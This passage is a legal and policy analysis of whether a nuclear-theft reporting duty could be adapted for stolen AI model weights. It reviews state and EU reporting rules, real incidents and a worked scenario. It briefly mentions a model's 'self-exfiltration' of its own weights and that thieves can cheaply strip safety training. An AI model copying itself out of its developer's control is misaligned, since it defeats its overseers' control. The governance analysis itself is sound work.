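The government may also learn of a theft from employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A security engineer could therefore lawfully tell a federal agency about some thefts that the company has no duty to report under SB 53. General rules on cyber incidents may also require the company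 to tell others, such as investors.

### The European Union's five days

The EU's AI Act contains a binding duty, but it too depends on harm. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not on the list. The Act's *Recital 115* mentions model theft, but as something companies should guard against.

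The code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, gives a company five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". "Exfiltration" means copying the weights out of the company's systems, and "self-exfiltration" means that the model does it. The five days begin when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

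A company that wanted to avoid reporting a theft could make two arguments. First, Measure 9.3 applies when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, and a model that was only copied did nothing to cause it. Second, the glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, so a theft that caused none of the listed harms might not be a "serious incident".

Neither objection is convincing. The brackets around "self-" show that the drafters meant to include copying by people as well as by the model. They also set a deadline for exfiltration separate from those for deaths, damaged infrastructure and harm to property, which would serve little purpose if a company could wait for one of those harms before reporting. The code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves its aim of reducing risk. But the AI Office would have a stronger case if the Commission confirmed in writing that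 a theft must be reported even if none of those harms has followed.

The code is also more specific than Article 5 of the CPPNM about what a report must contain. The company must give the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response so far. It must also pass on any recommendation it has for the authorities, which could include warning another country. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that don't yet know everything report what they know and record what is missing, and there is a template for doing so. One of the code's recitals states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make an embarrassing theft easier to report.

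Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission says that most relevant providers have signed. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but it may comply in another way and could argue that the Act does not cover a theft that has caused no harm.

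If someone steals weights in San Francisco from an American company that signed the code, and nobody is hurt, the company has promised to tell the EU within five days, but California law does not require it to tell the state. The American government might object to the company telling the EU if it considered the theft a matter of national security. The code lets companies redact parts of their routine reports on a model where their own country's security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions that EU law requires.

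### May the authorities tell another country?

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft count if nobody is harmed? | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, on the better reading |
| Whom must the company tell? | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
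| How soon? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| May the authority tell foreign governments? | Not mentioned | Possibly | Not mentioned | Yes, for some regulators |

California and Illinois allow their officials to share a report with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Neither list includes foreign governments, so a California official who wanted to warn Japan would presumably have to ask the federal government to do it. Neither law requires the state to inform the federal government, and both direct officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security before sharing a report.

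The RAISE Act is looser, because it lets New York's office send reports to "other governmental entities" without defining the phrase. That could include a foreign regulator, although the legislature was probably thinking of American agencies.

EU law gives the clearest permission to tell other countries. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have agreed to keep it confidential. The article's secrecy rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings, including across borders, but it creates no new duty to warn anyone. The permission refers to "regulatory authorities", and the people best placed to look for stolen weights may instead work for the police or an intelligence service.

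The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work much more closely with other governments, because companies' reports would give it unique information. If the Office received a report of stolen weights, it might be the only public body outside the United States to know about the theft.

### No duty between governments

The closest thing to a treaty duty is Article 25 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A stolen model could have such effects, so a government could cite the article when it sends a warning. But the article does not mention theft and sets no deadline. Parties also need not apply the treaty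 to AI activities that protect their national security, and a government could argue that this exempts its response to foreign spies.

Police could warn other countries through the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. The treaty allows a party to send another party information from its investigations without waiting for a request, and it requires each party to have a contact available day and night. The government that has the information decides whether to send a warning.

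Summit commitments are weaker still, because they are not binding. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and to share sensitive details of their safety work with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. The G7's code of conduct from October 2023 encourages developers to work towards reporting incidents, including to governments. Neither document covers what governments tell each other.

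Several governments have set up AI institutes, which formed an international network in November 2024. The network works mainly on methods for testing models. Its members could warn each other informally, but membership does not oblige anyone to report a theft.

Talks between American and Chinese officials in July 2026 touched on a related dispute. Washington accuses Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese side defended this as a standard technique, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation does not require access to the weights, so a rule on stolen weights would not settle that dispute, and the talks do not appear to have produced one. An American official who suspected Chinese spies of a theft would also be reluctant to tell Beijing how much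 the investigators knew.

Research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published draft treaties on advanced AI, but no government has adopted one.

### Known leaks and break-ins

No frontier developer appears to have confirmed that a spy or criminal stole the weights of one of its leading closed models, though some less closely guarded weights have leaked. In March 2023 someone posted LLaMA, a model Meta had shared with selected researchers, on an internet forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Governments could read about both leaks in the news, but a thief who wanted to use a model secretly would not publish it. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how quickly a government would hear of a more serious theft.

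*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. The company told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the FBI or the public, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to judge that, and it could not help check without knowing about the break-in.

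On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

The other was a break-in at Anthropic, reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules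 of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Law enforcement knew about the OpenAI case because it made an arrest. There is no public sign that the American government told another country about either event, and with no weights missing, it had little reason to. Other governments had to rely on the two companies' statements that the weights were safe. If the intruders at Anthropic had copied a model and hurt nobody, California's law would not have required a report, but the EU code would have called for one.

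California will soon publish its first official figures on critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the Office of Emergency Services to report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office's report will contain only anonymised totals, which will probably exclude any theft of weights that has injured nobody.

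## Which parts of Article 5 would work for stolen model weights?

Named contacts, the duty to pass on a credible threat and the protection of confidential warnings would work for stolen model weights with small changes. The duty to return stolen material would not work. The words "concerned" and "military purposes" already give governments some room to stay silent about uranium, and would let them stay silent about almost any theft of weights.

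### How a copied file differs from a can of uranium

In the invented case of the missing cans, the laboratory discovered the theft by counting its stock. A developer can't detect stolen weights that way, because copying leaves the original file in place. Staff have to notice the copying itself, for example from a login at an odd hour or an unusual amount of data leaving the network.

Copying is also fast. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 2.2 hours. A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days. But once one copy is outside, the thief can make more without that limit.

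Someone who buys stolen uranium still has to build a weapon from it, but stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable computers. RAND, an American research institute, writes that an attacker would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out such safeguards and redistribute the modified model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

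Stolen uranium has to travel by road, sea or air, so the countries along its likely route have the most reason to worry. But a thief can use a stolen model to attack a hospital on the other side of the world without moving the weights there.

### What would count as a theft?

"Unlawful taking" describes copying poorly, because the owner still has the file. In 1978, for example, an English court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. A government that wanted to say nothing about a theft could exploit this. The trigger would work for weights if it referred instead to a copy that leaves the developer's control without authorisation, and a treaty should use that wording. It would cover an engineer who takes home weights they may use only at work, and a model that copies itself to an outside server.

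The trigger should not cover distillation, which leaves the weights where they are. News reports can blur the difference between distillation and the theft of weights. In September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), called this the theft of trade secrets. The Chinese embassy had dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

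If distillation counted, the duty to inform would apply almost continuously. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. No single exchange marks the moment of a theft. Governments would also have to agree that distillation was unlawful before they could sign. If distillation were left out, the duty would not cover a method that can pass on much of a model's ability. But a company that uses it still has to train a new model, which leaves time for a public warning like the one the American agencies gave.

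The duty to pass on a credible threat would work for weights, and it matters more for them than for uranium. Police who hear of a uranium theft a day late may still find the uranium, but nobody can undo the copying of weights, so a warning is most valuable before the copying starts. Foreign police may be the first to learn, for instance, that a criminal is selling an engineer's password. The Convention does not define "credible", but a treaty on weights would have to, because large developers face constant attempts to break in. The definition should include the sale of a working password but exclude an anonymous boast.

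### When to tell, and whom

"As soon as possible" is too weak for weights because it lets an embarrassed government decide how long to wait. A limit in hours would be better. No realistic deadline is short enough to prevent a copy that takes 2.2 hours, but earlier notice gives other countries more time to prepare. Hospitals and power companies can install overdue security updates, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can search for the file.

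The rule on whom to inform fails as written. A government could honestly conclude that every state is concerned, because a stolen model could harm any of them, or that none is, because nothing points to a particular victim. Identifying where a thief could run the model would partly solve this. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. Such a list would help investigators decide where to search, but it would miss countries that a thief might attack. Informing every party would be simpler.

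Informing everyone creates a harder problem. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves, and their governments would learn from the notice that the developer had discovered the theft. Article 5 has no exception for suspects. To avoid informing a suspected state, a government would have to make the strange argument that the state did not appear to be concerned, or rely on the security exception in Article 6(2).

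The United States and China may soon face this problem. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither country's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

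The theft of an American model could fit that description, but officials who suspected Chinese spies would be unlikely to use the channel to report it. They would have more reason to use it if criminals had taken the weights, since both governments would want to stop the thieves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives cross-border crime as one reason rivals work together, and mentions Chinese and American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

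### Contacts and secrecy

The point of contact is the easiest part to borrow. Each government names an office, and the parties exchange a list. It needs only one change, a requirement to answer at all hours, which the 1986 accident treaty already contains. The channel between China and the United States shows why the point of contact is worth settling early. In mid-November 2026, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

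The duty to protect confidential warnings would work for weights much as it does for uranium. Article 6(1) also requires the sender's consent before a state passes a confidential warning to third parties. This rule would cause more trouble, because the people who need to act often work for private companies, such as cloud providers. The sender should therefore consent in advance to sharing the warning with these companies as well as with other governments.

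The grounds for withholding information in Article 6(2) are too broad for weights, because almost everything about a frontier model is a trade secret and many governments regard the best models as a security matter. Commercial secrecy has obstructed a security treaty before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. A treaty on weights could let a government withhold how the thief got in but still require it to disclose the theft.

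### Help, return and military models

The duty to assist would partly work for stolen weights. Another country's police can seize a server, preserve its records and question a suspect, but they need a description of the stolen file to recognise it. The developer can supply a hash, a short code computed from the file that identifies an exact copy without revealing the weights. A thief can defeat this check by changing a single number in the file, and a fuller description would reveal more about the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar limit in the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. It could share them because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

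The duty to return stolen material would not work for model weights. A country that returns uranium no longer has it, but a country that returns a seized server can keep a copy of the weights and study the model for years. Returning the server also does nothing about copies held elsewhere. A treaty on weights could instead require the country that finds them to delete them and never use them, though nobody could easily check whether it had complied.

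Verification methods for AI agreements would be of limited help with this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but a government would need far fewer chips to study one stolen model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to the data centre where the developer trained them, and estimates that this could be feasible within one to five years. The security would have to withstand insiders working for the host country. If it did, thefts would be rarer, but it would not help a country whose weights had already been stolen.

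The CPPNM's exclusion of military material would cover far too much if applied to model weights. Governments can keep uranium for weapons apart from uranium for power stations, but the same weights can help both a student and a military planner. A model might therefore count as "used or retained for military purposes" as soon as an army bought a licence. A workable exclusion would cover only models built solely for armed forces.

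Article 2(4)(b) also excludes some official activities of a state's military from the Convention, and these might include theft by a military hacking unit. A treaty on weights should apply whoever the thief is, though governments that run such units would probably resist this.

| Element of Article 5 and related rules | Verdict for weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Works if reworded | The thief copies the file and takes nothing away |
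| Credible threat | Works | Only an early warning can prevent the loss |
| Timing | Too weak | Copying takes hours, and "as soon as possible" has no limit |
| States to inform | Fails as written | All states may be concerned, or none |
| Point of contact | Works | It costs little, but someone must answer at night |
| Confidentiality | Works in part | It protects warnings, but also excuses silence |
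| Assistance | Works in part | Police can seize servers but can't recover every copy |
| Return of the material | Fails | Giving back one copy leaves the others |
| Exclusion of military use | Fails as written | One model can serve civilians and soldiers |

### Is it worth borrowing?

Article 5's point of contact would be easy to copy for stolen model weights. A government can name one within days, without first agreeing how developers should guard them. But the contact might have nothing to pass on unless domestic law also requires developers to report thefts, and most existing AI laws do not require this when the theft has hurt nobody.

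Article 5 also covers threats, so a government need not wait for proof of a loss before warning others. An intelligence agency may still hesitate if a warning could expose its source, but a useful warning can be short and leave the source out. For example, a state could act on "Someone is selling a password to the systems of an AI developer in your country" without learning who overheard the sale.

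The Convention has also attracted 165 parties, including rivals such as India and Pakistan, perhaps because its duty to inform demands so little. Modest rules can be strengthened later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, while today's are extensive. But the 2005 Amendment, adopted 26 years after the Convention, left Article 5's duty to report thefts almost unchanged.

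Article 5's duty to warn other states is rarely seen in use, because few nuclear thefts qualify and governments keep warnings confidential. There is therefore little evidence that it works, but this does not show that a similar duty for weights would fail. A new treaty could avoid the uncertainty by requiring parties to publish each year how many notices they had sent.

The criticism that states have too much discretion for the duty to bind them is stronger for weights, because the exceptions would cover even more thefts of weights than of uranium. Drafters can remove much of that discretion, but each exception they remove gives some governments a reason not to sign.

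AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA to act as depositary. This would be a small problem for keeping a list of contacts, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state or the head of an international organisation to be a depositary. Interpreting a notice would be harder. The IAEA employs people who can judge how dangerous a missing batch of uranium is, but a small country warned about stolen weights would have no comparable body to ask. The network of national AI institutes might help if its members agreed to.

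Researchers who compare nuclear and AI agreements mostly advise against copying an institution whole. Gomes, for example, favours an institution similar in role to the IAEA but not identical to it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found many doubts about an "IAEA for AI", because software is intangible and changes quickly, and private companies play a leading part. According to one of these works, releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it helps show which nuclear rules would fail for AI.

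That literature mostly covers agreements that limit what states may build, so its warnings about verification apply only partly to a duty to warn. Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention relied too much on what states reported about themselves and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme that defectors later exposed. A duty to report stolen weights would also rely on self-reporting. But hiding a theft mainly spares a government embarrassment, which is a smaller benefit than gaining weapons, so weaker checks may be enough. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among the verification methods that need no new technology. Both could expose an unreported theft.

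*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that two countries start by exchanging disclosures in a standard format, which other countries could later adopt. If the channel between China and the United States opens, the two governments could use it to start exchanging such disclosures about thefts, provided they agree that a theft counts as an incident.

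### An example: a terabyte copied overnight

Suppose a treaty copies Article 5 and its exceptions word for word, but replaces "nuclear material" with "model weights". States E, F, G and H are parties. State E is home to a frontier developer whose best unreleased model takes up one terabyte.

| Hours since copying began | What people know | Must a government inform another state? |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | Police in State F find a criminal selling a password to the developer's systems | State F must tell State E if it finds the threat credible |
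| 0 to 2.2 | Nobody notices a thief copying the weights to a rented server in State F | No |
| 10 | The developer sees that a terabyte left overnight, but not what it was | No |
| 34 | Access logs show that it was the weights | No, because State E's government has not heard |
| 60 | The developer tells State E's government | Yes, but State E decides whom to tell |
| 66 | Investigators find that a second copy went to State G, and suspect its intelligence service | State F, clearly; State G, arguably |

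State F's police doubt that the password works, so they say nothing. They could have stopped the theft, but without a definition of "credible" it would be hard to show that they had broken the treaty.

After learning of the theft, the developer spends 26 hours consulting its lawyers. Article 5 doesn't require it to report the theft because the article binds only governments, and State E's law doesn't require a report because nobody is hurt. When State E learns of the theft, it calls State F, whose police seize the server at hour 70. State F now holds a copy of the most advanced model in State E. It must ensure the return of the weights, but it can do so and still keep a copy.

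State E does not tell State G, arguing that a notice would jeopardise its security. It does not tell State H either, because nothing suggests that State H is in particular danger. A month later, criminals who have bought a third copy use it to attack hospitals in State H. State E has probably complied with the treaty throughout.

### The same theft under a tighter clause

The following clause is an invented illustration of how drafters could close these gaps. No government has proposed it.

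> A party with reasonable grounds to suspect that a copy of a covered model's weights has left the developer's control without authority shall notify the point of contact of every other party, except any it reasonably suspects of involvement, within 24 hours. If the copy has not yet left the developer's control, the party shall immediately notify only the party where the developer keeps the weights. A notice of a suspected loss shall name the model, describe its most dangerous known capabilities and state how certain the loss is, but may omit other details. Each party shall require developers to report such suspicions to its point of contact within 12 hours, even if no one has been harmed.

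At hour −20, State F would have to call State E at once, since an offer to sell a password is a reasonable ground for suspicion even if the seller might be lying. The developer could then cancel the password before anyone used it. State F would warn only State E, because telling every government about a password for sale might attract more buyers.

If State F still missed the threat, the unexplained terabyte at hour 10 would require the developer to report by hour 22, and State E would have to notify the other parties by hour 46. State F would hear at least a day earlier than under Article 5's wording, assuming that State E would otherwise have called shortly before the seizure at hour 70. State H would have about a month to protect its hospitals. State E could no longer wait for certainty, decide that no other state was concerned, or use a secrecy law to hide the theft itself.

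The clause would also help State G. Investigators do not suspect State G until hour 66, so at hour 46 State E would have no reason to leave it out. State G's intelligence service would learn that the developer had noticed the theft, and could move its copy before anyone traced it. An earlier report might speed up the tracing, but State E could not count on that.

False alarms are another problem. The terabyte might have been a routine backup that somebody forgot to record. If the treaty had 138 parties, as the CPPNM Amendment does, State E would have to alert up to 137 offices and then admit its mistake. After a few such messages, some offices would stop taking them seriously. A real notice would also probably leak from one of the offices, and its description of the model's dangerous capabilities could attract buyers for the stolen copy.

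The treaty would also have to define a "covered model". California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is one option, but Gomes warns that such thresholds leave out smaller models that people can run on ordinary computers. A lower threshold would miss fewer of the models that matter, but it would also produce more notices about models that hardly do.

Finally, the few countries with frontier developers would bear most of the burden, while every party would receive the warnings. The United States and China would have the most embarrassing news to share and might refuse to join. If they did join, they could receive the kind of call that State F should have made at hour −20.
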